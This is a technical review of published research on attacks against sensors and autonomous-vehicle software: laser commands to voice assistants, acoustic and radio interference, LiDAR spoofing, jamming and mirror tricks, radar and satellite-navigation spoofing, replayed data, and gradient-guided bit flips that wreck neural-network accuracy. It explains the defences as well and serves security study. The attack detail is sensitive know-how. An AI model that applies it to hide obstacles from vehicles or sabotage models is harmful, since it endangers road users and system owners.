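Five milliwatts is the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States. The "at least" figures are the lengths of the two corridors, so the true maximum ranges may be longer. The phone figures make the attack look easier than it would be in practice, because phones check who is speaking and the experimenters had set them up with the same voice that they used for the commands. A real attacker would have to imitate the owner's voice. The smart speakers accepted any voice by default.

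The speech software also affected the power required. One Facebook device needed 1 milliwatt to respond to "Alexa" and 6 milliwatts to respond to "Hey Portal", with the same microphone.

To find the cause, Sugawara and colleagues opened a microphone and shone a laser on its parts separately. Less than 0.1 milliwatts on the chip saturated the output, because light creates a current in transistors. Covering the chip with opaque resin stopped this, but the microphone still responded when the laser hit the membrane, probably because the light made it vibrate. Some manufacturers already cover the chip, but this removes only the stronger effect.

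### Motion sensors

Drones, phones and cars use accelerometers to measure acceleration and gyroscopes to measure rotation. Both have microscopic moving parts that sound can cause to resonate. Xiao and colleagues found a maximum range of 7.7 metres for sound attacks on these sensors. The attacker has to know the resonant frequency and usually needs an audio amplifier, which makes the equipment hard to carry or hide.

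Zheng and colleagues built a rig that searches for weaknesses in sensors automatically. It places speakers, a laser and a radio transmitter 10 centimetres from a bare sensor, emits a signal, and then varies the signals that produce the largest or most novel changes in the output. On 13 sensors of nine types, the rig found 46 weaknesses, including six that nobody had reported before. Sound disturbed both of the accelerometers and both of the gyroscopes.

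A motionless accelerometer lying flat should read 1 g on its vertical axis, due to gravity, and zero on the other two. Resonance alone makes the readings fluctuate. Saturation or aliasing can cause a steady shift, which is more useful to an attacker. One of the accelerometers showed no shift from saturation because the sound never overloaded its amplifier.

According to Xiao and colleagues, a drone's flight controller is largely immune to oscillations faster than about 5 hertz. A false 2,003-hertz vibration would have little effect on it, but the same vibration aliased to 3 hertz could disturb it. A steady gyroscope error is worse because software adds up the gyroscope's readings to track direction. A false rotation of 1 degree per second becomes an error of 60 degrees after a minute unless another sensor corrects it.

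Practising on another device of the same model helps an attacker less here than it does with lasers. Two of the parts that Zheng and colleagues tested had also been tested in earlier studies, but the vulnerable frequencies did not match exactly. They suspect differences between production batches. Sugawara and colleagues found that their laser attack worked on other devices of the same model without adjustment.

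Radio waves also affected the accelerometers. This is somewhat surprising because Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary radio interference rarely disturbs such sensors, whose internal parts are only micrometres across and far too small to act as antennas. The wiring around the bare sensor on the test rig may have picked up the signal. If so, the result would depend as much on how a manufacturer mounts the sensor as on the sensor itself.

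Better filters before the converter reduce aliasing but, as with microphones, do not prevent saturation earlier in the chain. Sampling at slightly random intervals spreads the false tone out as noise, so it no longer forms a slow wave. This prevents precise spoofing but still leaves the sensor open to jamming. Xiao and colleagues also suggest building several moving parts with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that a single tone cannot disturb them all.

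### Cameras

Light striking a camera's pixel releases electrons, and each pixel can hold only a limited number. A strong enough laser fills, or saturates, the pixels, and that part of the image turns white whatever is in front of the camera. Xiao and colleagues report ranges of more than 10 metres with handheld equipment that costs less than 100 dollars. The attacker does not need to know anything about the camera, since all light sensors saturate. However, holding the beam on a distant lens often requires a fixed mount.

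Blinding a camera with a laser is jamming, because the attacker cannot choose what the image shows. An optical filter could block the laser's colour, but it would also remove that colour from the image, and the attacker could switch to a laser of another colour.

Electromagnetic interference can alter an image more subtly. Studies reviewed by Zheng and colleagues used radio signals to add noise to images or change pixel colours through the wires that carry data from the image sensor. Zheng and colleagues' own tests found weaknesses in a CCD camera, an older design that passes the charge from its pixels along the chip to be read out. They could not explain one of these effects. They list no weakness for a CMOS camera, the type in most phones, but they used an unamplified transmitter and did not test either camera with lasers.

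Short range is the main obstacle to such attacks. Radio attacks on sensors often work only within 10 centimetres, according to Xiao and colleagues, and much of the equipment costs more than 10,000 dollars. Interference sent along a power cable can travel more than 10 metres and reach every sensor on the same supply, so adding a second camera may not protect the system.

Metal enclosures and good grounding reduce the energy that reaches the circuits. Most electronic products must also pass electromagnetic compatibility tests, which check that they tolerate ordinary interference. Zheng and colleagues say these tests cover too few frequencies, signal strengths and waveforms to reveal what a deliberate attacker could do. For cameras that read an image row by row, Xiao and colleagues list another defence, which is to read the rows in random order. An attacker who times interference to hit certain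 rows then produces scattered lines rather than a chosen pattern.

### LiDAR

A LiDAR measures distance by timing each pulse's round trip, so a false echo that arrives 1 nanosecond after the real one moves a point 15 centimetres further away, and a 100-nanosecond delay moves it 15 metres.

The first attack, in 2015, recorded a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back. This could create false points only farther from the LiDAR than the attacker, because the copy couldn't arrive sooner than a reflection from the attacker's position. From 2017, attackers used a light sensor to learn the LiDAR's scanning rhythm and predict its next pulses. They could then send a false echo early enough to place a point between themselves and the LiDAR.

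Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 false points, up from about 200 in earlier work. That was enough to draw a recognisable car or person. But of the nine LiDARs they tested, they could inject a chosen shape into only one, the Velodyne VLP-16, an older model that almost all earlier studies had relied on. Many newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses to avoid interfering with one another, so an attacker cannot predict when to fire. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which attacks the software that uses LiDAR to work out a robot's position, has the same limitation.

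An attacker can make objects disappear even if the LiDAR fires its pulses at random times. A LiDAR with a range of 150 metres waits 1 microsecond for each echo. If the attacker sends pulses more often than that, at least one arrives during every wait and drowns out the real echo. The points that should have outlined a pedestrian are then scattered at random distances. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used this method to remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

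They call this spoofing, while *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) calls it jamming. "Jamming" describes the signal better because the attacker cannot choose where the points go. The effect may still resemble spoofing if the driving system's software discards the scattered points and treats the road as clear. According to the 2026 paper, software that receives only the resulting points has little chance of recovering the scene because the false points are statistically similar to real ones.

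**Pulse fingerprinting.** Some newer LiDARs send pulses in pairs and accept only echoes with the right interval between them. A rapid train of attack pulses can match this interval without being timed to it. If the pulses are 20 nanoseconds apart, the train contains pairs separated by 20, 40, 60 nanoseconds and so on, so one pair is always within 10 nanoseconds of the expected interval. Firing this fast overheats the laser, which at first limited the attack. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) avoided overheating by letting the laser cool while the LiDAR scanned elsewhere. They removed at least 96% of the points within the attacked angles, even with fingerprinting enabled. More elaborate fingerprints would need more pulses, but the total laser power must remain safe for people's eyes.

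Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues built a LiDAR chip that fingerprints its signal without additional pulses (*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, 2026). The LiDAR sends pulses in pairs and varies both the interval between the two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. If it sends them at strengths of 5 and 3 and 1% of the light returns, the echoes have strengths of 0.05 and 0.03, so the ratio is unchanged. An attacker would have to guess both the interval and the ratio.

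During an attack with a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of measurements remained correct with the new fingerprint and none without it. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check afterwards on a computer, so the chip has not yet checked pulse pairs in real time under attack. They worked indoors and tested only the rapid-pulse attack. They note that stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require additional defences.

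An attacker can redirect a LiDAR's own pulses with a mirror, without any electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used flat mirrors costing about 60 dollars in total. If a beam hits a mirror 10 metres away and then an object 5 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR places a point 15 metres away in the beam's original direction, where there may be nothing. A mirror tilted differently can hide a real obstacle by deflecting the beam away from it. The timing measurement is correct, but the assumption that the light travelled in a straight line is wrong. Fingerprinting would not detect this, because both pulses of a pair take the same path.

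LiDAR electronics may also respond to signals other than light, and *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes attacks of this cross-field kind.

### Radar and satellite navigation

Car radars commonly send a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily and compare each echo with the wave they are sending at that moment. The echo comes from a wave sent earlier, so its frequency is lower, and the radar calculates the distance from the difference. If the frequency rises by 15 megahertz every microsecond, an object 50 metres away returns its echo after a third of a microsecond, and the difference is 5 megahertz.

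An attacker beside that object can receive the wave and send it back with its frequency raised by 3 megahertz. The difference falls to 2 megahertz, so the simple radar in this example reads 20 metres. A copied and shifted radar wave can make an object seem closer or further away, while a copied LiDAR pulse can only make it seem further away. Jamming is simpler and needs only enough radio noise in the same band. Radars can change their frequencies at random, which defeats an attacker who has prepared a signal in advance but not necessarily one who copies each wave as it arrives.

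A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. An error of 100 nanoseconds changes the measured distance to a satellite by 30 metres, twice the error it would cause in a LiDAR, because satellite signals travel one way while LiDAR pulses travel out and back. The signals reach the ground weaker than the receiver's own background noise, so even a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. A spoofing attacker imitates the signals of several satellites and adjusts their delays to fit a false location. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022), a review, calls this technique more mature than other kinds of sensor spoofing. Interference with satellite navigation also occurs outside laboratories.

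Satellite signals carry data, so unlike an echo they can include a cryptographic signature. A signature prevents an attacker from forging a satellite's message but not from rebroadcasting a real one. If an attacker receives genuine signals with an antenna elsewhere and retransmits them, the target receiver computes that antenna's position. Antennas that can distinguish signals by direction offer some protection, because real satellites are spread across the sky while a single transmitter is in one place. These antennas also make the receiver larger and more expensive.

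### From the bench to the road

In most of these experiments, neither the attacker nor the sensor moved. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed eight earlier LiDAR studies, which used ranges of 1 to 15 metres and targets moving no faster than 5 kilometres per hour. At 100 metres, small flaws in the optics, errors in locating the target and delays in the motors can together make the beam miss by several metres. The LiDAR is also hard to find at that distance. An ordinary camera could detect it only up to 5 metres away, so the researchers used an infrared camera that detects the LiDAR's laser light. This let them sustain the attack on a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour.

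These experiments also did not fully test the effects of weather and daylight. Sugawara and colleagues measured the range of their attacks in corridors, although they also controlled devices from a separate building and through closed windows. Nonaka and colleagues tested the effect of bright ambient light only in simulation. Rain and fog scatter both the attacker's laser and the LiDAR's, so it isn't obvious whether bad weather helps or hinders an attack.

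An attack succeeds only if the false reading also affects the output of the model that interprets it. The voice experiments tested this, since they counted only commands that the assistant recognised. Xiao and colleagues note, however, that commands injected by ultrasound do not easily pass a check of the speaker's identity. Many LiDAR experiments measured only the sensor's output. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduced the 2017 attack on a VLP-16 to test whether false points would also affect Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It describes the limits of adding false points without taking the model into account. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) similarly cites 2019 experiments in which machine-learning object detection made LiDAR spoofing difficult.

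Early attacks produced too few points to form a convincing object, so attackers looked for small patterns that the model mistook for a car. With better equipment, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could inject thousands of points and make a detector report an object close in front of the LiDAR without exploiting any weakness in the model. This result applies only to older LiDARs, into which attackers can inject chosen shapes, and not to newer ones with random timing.

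## Vehicle tests: when a false reading becomes a false action

In most self-driving systems, a false LiDAR reading, such as a car where there is none, passes through several programs before it can make the vehicle brake. A detector finds objects in each LiDAR scan or camera image, and sensor fusion combines the findings from different sensors. A tracker links the objects from one scan to the next and works out how they are moving, and a predictor estimates where they will be in a few seconds. Localisation software works out where the vehicle itself is. A planner uses all this to choose a path and speed, and a controller operates the steering, throttle and brakes. Any of these programs can discard a false reading, pass it on or make it worse.

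*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones to find out which false sensor readings change what the vehicle does. It maps each type of attack as a System Error Propagation Graph, whose nodes are the attack, the errors it causes in each program and the physical result, such as a collision. One node leads to the next only under stated conditions, which include precision (how exactly the attacker controls the error) and continuity (how reliably the error persists from scan to scan). Distance also matters, because a vehicle brakes hard only for nearby objects.

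### The ghost car

In Zhang, Luo and colleagues' main example, an attacker injects LiDAR points to create a ghost car. The direct way to force hard braking is to put the ghost right in front of the vehicle. This is difficult, especially within 5 metres, because a real car that close returns a dense cloud of points, and the attacker can inject only a limited number within a narrow angle. Newer LiDARs also have features that resist injection.

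A ghost at medium range needs fewer points, but it has to move. Suppose it appears 30 metres ahead in the next lane and drifts towards the vehicle's lane at 1 metre per second. If the lanes are 3 metres apart, the predictor places the ghost in the vehicle's lane in 3 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 36 km/h covers 30 metres in that time, so the planner brakes to avoid a predicted collision while the ghost is still far away.

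The attacker must keep the ghost's movement consistent for this to work. If an attack succeeded independently in 75% of scans, it would succeed in six scans in a row only 18% of the time. A tracker makes the attack easier because it fills in occasional gaps. Even so, one study in the review found that sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

### Where errors stop

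The tracker's tolerance for missed detections helps a ghost object persist, but it also protects real objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one scan, the tracker keeps the pedestrian's track, so an attacker who wants to hide someone has to make the detector miss them for many scans.

Details of the driving software can also stop an attack. Baidu's Apollo software uses its neural-network predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Elsewhere, it predicts movement mainly from lane information. In one physical experiment, attackers placed objects around a parked car to disturb its detected position, and the victim's software braked hard to give way to the parked car. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that this attack would fail in Apollo, which does not predict the movement of a stationary car. Many researchers test attacks on a detector, tracker and predictor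 they connected themselves, without such rules.

Design choices in the tracker and predictor can also create weaknesses. Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded driving data. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car's history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the system made no prediction for the car, although the sensors had detected it throughout.

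The graphs are a guide to reasoning but do not give the probability that an attack will succeed. Two experts drew each one by hand and then resolved their disagreements. When 15 security researchers reviewed graphs of attacks they knew well, at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every measure, but only 53% approved of how they represented uncertainty.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also exclude systems built on foundation models and end-to-end driving models, in which one neural network turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. An end-to-end model may have no separate tracker to discard a ghost that appears only once, although it may learn to do something similar from sequences of images. It also lacks the hand-written rules that block some attacks on Apollo. The conditions in the graphs may therefore not hold for end-to-end models, which need separate tests.

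### Making a vehicle stop or miss an obstacle

The 2019 experiments in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* were an early attempt to trace the effects of a false reading as far as the planner. The attackers could reliably create only 60 false points, while a real car produces about a thousand, so they had to find an arrangement that would fool Apollo's detector.

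Apollo's detector divided the ground into cells and summarised the points in each cell by features such as their number, average height and brightness. It then gave each cell two scores, here called P and O, that helped decide whether the cell contained an obstacle. The attackers moved, rotated and stretched a set of false points to minimise

loss = Σ M · (1 − P · O)

where the sum runs over all cells and M gives more weight to those near the chosen position. The loss is smallest when both scores are close to 1 there. The search often got stuck on poor solutions, but starting it from many positions raised average success from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, it created an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in about 75% of cases.

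The researchers added false readings to 300 recorded scans from a 64-beam Velodyne LiDAR rather than attacking a moving car. When they fed the altered scans to Apollo's planner, it ordered a stop from 43 km/h within one second. That deceleration, 12 metres per second squared, is more than most road cars can manage, but the simulator had no physics engine and assumed that the car did exactly what the software planned. In a second simulation, a car waiting at a traffic light did not move after the light turned green. Apollo drives round a stationary obstacle only if it has enough room, 15 metres by default, and the false obstacle was closer than that.

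Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later attacked real moving vehicles, using the infrared tracking and rapid laser pulses described in the previous section. With a car travelling at 60 km/h, they aimed at its LiDAR from 110 metres away and hid an object with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, about 5.4 seconds of driving. A car that first detects an obstacle at 20 metres has to brake immediately, at about 7 metres per second squared, to stop in time.

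The researchers' version of the attack for LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. A car that regained its view at that distance would have about 1.2 seconds to react before it had to brake that hard. They also injected more than 1,000 false points at 60 km/h. They assumed a straight, flat road and a known LiDAR height. Parts for the attack equipment cost about $2,300, and the signal generator, power supplies and laptop cost another $11,400.

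The trials at 60 km/h tested sensing and detection. In a separate trial, Autoware.ai, another open-source driving system, controlled the vehicle. It failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock car. The vehicle carried a Velodyne VLP-32c LiDAR and travelled at 5 km/h on a private road at night, according to the project website of Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, who chose this speed to avoid damaging the facilities.

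Yahia and colleagues also tested their mirrors on a Kia Soul controlled by Autoware.ai and fitted with an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR. A reflection from two mirror tiles appeared as an "unknown" object, which the software still treated as an obstacle. Four tiles produced a "car" with 65% confidence, and six tiles raised this to 74%. With six tiles, the Kia, driving itself at 8 km/h, stopped for the false obstacle in every successful attack. The angle of the mirrors determined where it stopped. At 60 degrees it stopped well before the turn, at 45 degrees partway into it, and at 30 degrees abruptly and very close to the false obstacle.

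In the removal test, a traffic cone stood 4 metres ahead of the stationary car, with a mirror between them. The cone vanished from the LiDAR data at all four mirror angles, and Autoware marked the space as free. Yahia and colleagues did not test the car driving towards the hidden cone. They studied collisions in simulation, where a ghost obstacle made the leading car brake from over 25 km/h and the car behind ran into it. Whether such a collision happens depends partly on how the following car drives, and the simulated one used only basic car-following rules.

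### Making a vehicle lose its position

Many self-driving vehicles find their position by scan matching. The software compares the latest LiDAR scan with earlier scans or a map and calculates which movement would line them up. In a long corridor, a robot can use the side walls to work out how far left or right it is, but only the end wall to work out how far along it is. If an attacker hides the end wall, the robot can easily misjudge its progress.

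Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, turned this idea into a score for finding the best place to attack. For each LiDAR point, they calculate

importance = |u · v|

The vector u is the direction in which the whole scan constrains the position least, v is the direction in which that point constrains it most, and both have length 1. In the corridor, u points along its length, so a point on the end wall has an importance of 1 and a point on a side wall has 0. A place is vulnerable if the important points lie close together, because a single laser device can alter only about 80 degrees of the view. Open areas are therefore more vulnerable than streets surrounded by buildings.

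Nagata and colleagues tested the attack on a ground robot with a VLP-32c, from up to 50 metres away. Hiding points caused position errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres in three localisation programs. Injecting a false wall caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres, so the paper's headline figure of at least 4.2 metres applies only to hiding points. All six errors far exceed the 0.29 metres that would take a car to the lane line on a local road, or the 0.74 metres on a highway.

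The errors are differences between estimated paths, and the experiment did not test whether a car would leave its lane. The test also favoured the attacker because the programs used LiDAR alone and the researchers limited its range to 50 metres, which removed distant landmarks that might have corrected the estimate. Injecting points worked better than hiding them in simulation, but hiding them worked better with the real equipment because it could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers.

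The 2026 successor, *D-SLAMSpoof*, works in places with many landmarks and against programs that combine LiDAR with inertial sensors. The attacker injects a fake flat wall or corner and moves it repeatedly towards and away from the vehicle. Scan matching ignores points that appear to move too far between scans, so the wall must move as fast as possible without crossing that limit. In the main simulation, the wall moved 49 metres in 5 seconds, or 0.98 metres per scan at ten scans a second, just below a limit of 1 metre.

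An attack counted as successful if it caused an error of at least 3 metres. In simulation, the moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of runs and a stationary one in 22.8%. Indoors, with a real VLP-16 and laser, the moving wall succeeded almost every time against all three programs. But this result comes from running each program 100 times on the same recorded data with different random settings, not from 100 physical attacks. The VLP-16 also lacks the random timing of newer LiDARs.

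| Experiment | LiDAR | Setting | Driving software in control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Sensor Attack* | Velodyne HDL-64E | Recorded scans, ghost 2–8 m ahead | Planner only, in simulation | Order to stop from 43 km/h |
| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, road trial | Commercial LiDARs | 60 km/h, from 110 m | No | Object hidden until 20 m away |
| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, Autoware trial | VLP-32c | 5 km/h | Yes | Crash into a mock car |
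| Yahia and colleagues, ghost | Ouster OS1-128 | 8 km/h | Yes | Needless stops |
| Yahia and colleagues, hidden cone | Ouster OS1-128 | Stationary, cone at 4 m | No | Space marked as free |
| Nagata and colleagues | VLP-32c | Ground robot, from up to 50 m | No | Position errors of 2.8–8.4 m |
| *D-SLAMSpoof* | VLP-16 | Sensor rig indoors | No | Errors of at least 3 m in nearly all runs |

### Altered, repeated and late data

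LiDAR scans and camera images travel from the sensors to the computer as digital messages. An attacker with access to the vehicle's internal network could alter, repeat, delay or drop these messages without using a laser.

*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes an attack that replays old scans. A self-driving car follows another vehicle travelling at 110 km/h. When the leading vehicle slows down, the attacker periodically replaces the current LiDAR scan with an old one. A scan records distances from the car, so the old scan shows the gap as it was before. If both vehicles were travelling at the same speed and the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the real gap is 3 metres shorter after one second and 12 metres after two. Freezing the LiDAR feed on its last scan would have the same effect. Dropping a single scan does less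 harm, because a tracker tolerates an occasional missed detection and software can easily detect missing data.

Attackers may be able to corrupt messages without joining the network. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which electromagnetic signals entered a drone's wiring and disrupted communication with its sensors. An outside attacker can also delay data by showing the camera or LiDAR a pattern that makes the detector do far more computation than usual. In some experiments, such patterns caused delays of more than 8 seconds.

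Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a recording of city driving, then ran BEVFusion, a model that combines LiDAR and camera data, on the altered recording. The model put objects in the wrong places and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in a second, so the delayed LiDAR data would show a parked vehicle 14 metres further away than the camera does. BEVFusion is particularly sensitive to LiDAR delays, so the same delay may affect other models less.

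False data from one sensor can also corrupt genuine data from another. A rotating LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second to complete a scan, during which a car travelling at 72 km/h moves 2 metres. This movement distorts the scan, so software corrects it using an estimate of the car's motion, which may come partly from satellite navigation. One attack spoofs the satellite signals so that the correction itself distorts the scan. Zhang, Luo and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical, because the attacker would need to know what the victim's LiDAR is detecting.

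Digital messages are easier to protect than light. If the sender adds a cryptographic signature, a sequence number and a timestamp, the receiver can detect altered, repeated, missing or late scans. But these measures don't help if the attacker controls the computer that signs the messages, or if the delay arises inside the detector. The review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues excludes network attacks on connected vehicles, so it offers little evidence of how well such protections work in cars.

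### Does sensor fusion protect a vehicle?

Fusion should make attacks harder, because an attacker who deceives one sensor still has to deal with the others. If a laser hides a pedestrian from the LiDAR, the camera may still detect them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite benchmark results in which fusion made systems more robust to attacks on a single sensor. They also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with fusion. The reported success rates of the other 55 may therefore be too high for vehicles that use fusion.

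How well fusion protects against an attack depends on how much weight it gives the attacked sensor. A common method gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its expected error. Suppose a car's LiDAR gives its position with an expected error of 0.05 metres and satellite navigation does so with an expected error of 1 metre, so their weights are 400 and 1. Shifting the satellite position by 4 metres through spoofing moves the combined estimate by only 1 centimetre, but shifting the LiDAR's estimate by 4 metres moves it by 3.99 metres.

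The weights can also change while the car is driving. If the LiDAR finds few landmarks and its expected error rises to 2 metres, satellite navigation gets 80% of the weight, and the same 4-metre spoof moves the estimate by 3.2 metres. In one attack in the review, the attacker waits for such moments, when satellite navigation can override more reliable sensors. The attack shifted the estimated position far enough to take a simulated vehicle off the road.

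In object detection, no simple rule for combining a camera and a LiDAR protects against both fake obstacles and hidden ones. If a car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by faking one in a single sensor's data. Requiring both sensors to agree lets an attacker cause a collision by hiding a real obstacle from just one of them. Real fusion models are more complex, but attackers have defeated them too. One attack altered only the LiDAR data, in a region chosen so that the LiDAR would dominate the combined result. Another used a specially shaped object that neither the camera nor the LiDAR detected.

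The experiments suggest that fusion stops many attacks designed for a single sensor but does not reliably stop an attacker who has planned for it. The mirror tests do not show how well fusion works on the road, because the detector in Yahia and colleagues' car used only LiDAR.

### Consistency checks and false alarms

Fusion merges readings into one estimate, while a consistency check compares them and raises an alarm if they disagree. A check can therefore catch an attack that corrupts the fused estimate. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* defeats programs that combine LiDAR with inertial sensors, but the paper detects it with a separate check that compares the direction and speed from LiDAR localisation with those from the inertial sensors. A laser cannot alter the inertial readings, so a false wall makes the two estimates disagree.

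In two simulated tests, 96% of the check's alarms were correct (its precision), and it detected 97% of what it should have (its recall). Precision depends on how common attacks are. If half of the moments in a test were under attack, those figures would mean that the check raised a false alarm in about 4% of normal moments. At that rate, if only one moment in 10,000 were under attack on real roads, about one alarm in 400 would be genuine. A manufacturer would need to know the false-alarm rate in ordinary driving, including on rough roads and in bad weather, before relying on such a check.

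The vehicle also has to respond to an alarm. The *D-SLAMSpoof* defence switches to inertial navigation until the attack ends, which prevented large errors in simulation. But inertial estimates drift. An accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared would put the position off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds, although wheel sensors can reduce this. Stopping the car may be safer, but it helps an attacker who wants to block traffic.

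Other checks look for physically implausible LiDAR data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) among the papers that propose them. A real car blocks the laser from reaching anything behind it, so a 60-point ghost is suspicious if the LiDAR still detects the road through it. Mirrors can get past some of these checks. When Yahia and colleagues used them to hide the cone, the LiDAR data showed ordinary ground in its place, with no suspicious gap.

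Comparing LiDAR and camera data could expose a ghost obstacle created by a mirror, but the two sensors can also disagree when there is no attack. At night, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects, and a simple check would dismiss it as a ghost. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera instead. The mirror on the road appeared as a cool rectangle, and the place where the LiDAR detected a ghost car was no warmer than its surroundings. They warn that this works less well in hot weather, when objects and the road can have similar temperatures.

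*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing a car's LiDAR scan with those of nearby vehicles. The method assumes that an attacker can usually spoof only one vehicle at a time, so the other scans should reveal false or missing objects. It also estimates where the real obstacles are, and its control algorithm guarantees that the car avoids those positions. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and a car with no others nearby has nothing to compare its scan with. The method also relies on messages between cars, which a malicious participant could falsify without a laser.

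## Simulated bit flips: which bits of a model matter

Researchers can find out which bits of a model matter by flipping them one at a time in a copy and testing the copy after each flip, but this is slow because models have so many bits. *Terminal Brain Damage* estimated that a complete test of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, would take about 942 days on a computing cluster. Combining several flips in one attack creates far more possibilities, so researchers need a way to guess which bits are worth trying.

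### Progressive bit search

Training uses gradients to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. An attacker can use the same gradients to raise it. For a small change in a weight,

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients of all the weights, which can be used to estimate the effect of every possible bit flip.

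Suppose two weights are 8-bit integers with a step of 0.01. Weight A is 0.10 and has a gradient of −0.5. Weight B is 0.30 and has a gradient of 2.

| Flip | New value | Change in weight | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, top bit | −1.18 | −1.28 | +0.64 |
| A, second-highest bit | 0.74 | +0.64 | −0.32 |
| B, top bit | −0.98 | −1.28 | −2.56 |
| B, second-highest bit | 0.94 | +0.64 | +1.28 |

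The attacker does best by flipping the second-highest bit of B. Flipping the top bit would move B twice as far, but in the direction that improves the model.

The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weight, but real losses curve. The next term in the approximation is half the curvature times the square of the change. If the curvature for weight A is 2, flipping its top bit adds another 1.64, and the loss rises by about 2.28 instead of 0.64. For very large changes, the estimate is useless. Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight can change it by 10^36, and with a gradient of 0.001 the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 10^33. The true effect may be zero, because many networks pass their intermediate results through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, however large they are.

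Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, used the gradient only to choose candidates. Their program runs the model on a sample of 128 or 256 images and finds the most sensitive bit in each layer. It flips that bit if the flip should raise the loss, measures the actual loss and flips the bit back. After trying every layer, it keeps the single flip that raised the loss the most. Then it starts again on the altered model, because each flip changes the gradients of the other weights. The search doesn't need the images' correct labels, since it can treat the undamaged model's outputs as correct.

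### The 2019 experiments

Rakin and colleagues tested the search on 8-bit image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Flipping 13 of the 93 million weight bits in ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than 1%. AlexNet needed 17 flips, and the larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 11 each. These counts are medians of five runs, and the number of flips needed depends on which images the search uses. On a smaller task with ten categories, one 8-bit network needed 8 flips in one run and 31 in another.

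They chose 8-bit models because they considered floating-point ones too easy. In their test, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight broke ResNet-18. *Terminal Brain Damage* examined this weakness more systematically in 19 floating-point image classifiers. It counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. The researchers tried every bit in eight small models. In the five ImageNet models, they tried only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights, and found that 41% to 49% of those weights were vulnerable.

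The vulnerable share is close to half mainly because of ReLU. A positive weight that becomes huge produces huge positive results, which overwhelm the network's other values, while ReLU turns most of the results of a huge negative weight into zero. Replacing ReLU in one small model with a variant that lets negative numbers through raised the vulnerable share from 50% to 99%.

A blind attacker does badly because few bits are vulnerable. In VGG16, 42% of weights were vulnerable through the top exponent bit, but that is one of each weight's 32 bits, so a random flip has about a 1.3% chance of hitting a vulnerable bit. *Terminal Brain Damage* also cites an earlier experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million weights lowered a classifier's accuracy by no more than 5%.

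### Choosing bits without data

A gradient search needs sample inputs and enough computing power to run the model. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* dispensed with both by flipping only sign bits. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by −2w. A trained model is near a low point of its loss, where gradients are close to zero, so the curvature term dominates:

change in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (2w)² = 2 × curvature × w²

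If the curvature is similar for all the weights in a layer, bit flips in the largest weights do the most damage, and an attacker can find those weights by sorting.

The method adds two rules for image models. It considers only the first ten layers, and it flips the sign of at most one weight in each kernel, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to detect a feature such as an edge. For example, a kernel with the weights 2 and −2 outputs 0 over two pixels of equal brightness 1, because there is no edge. Flipping one sign changes the output to 4 or −4, a false edge. Flipping the other sign as well undoes the first flip and returns the output to 0.

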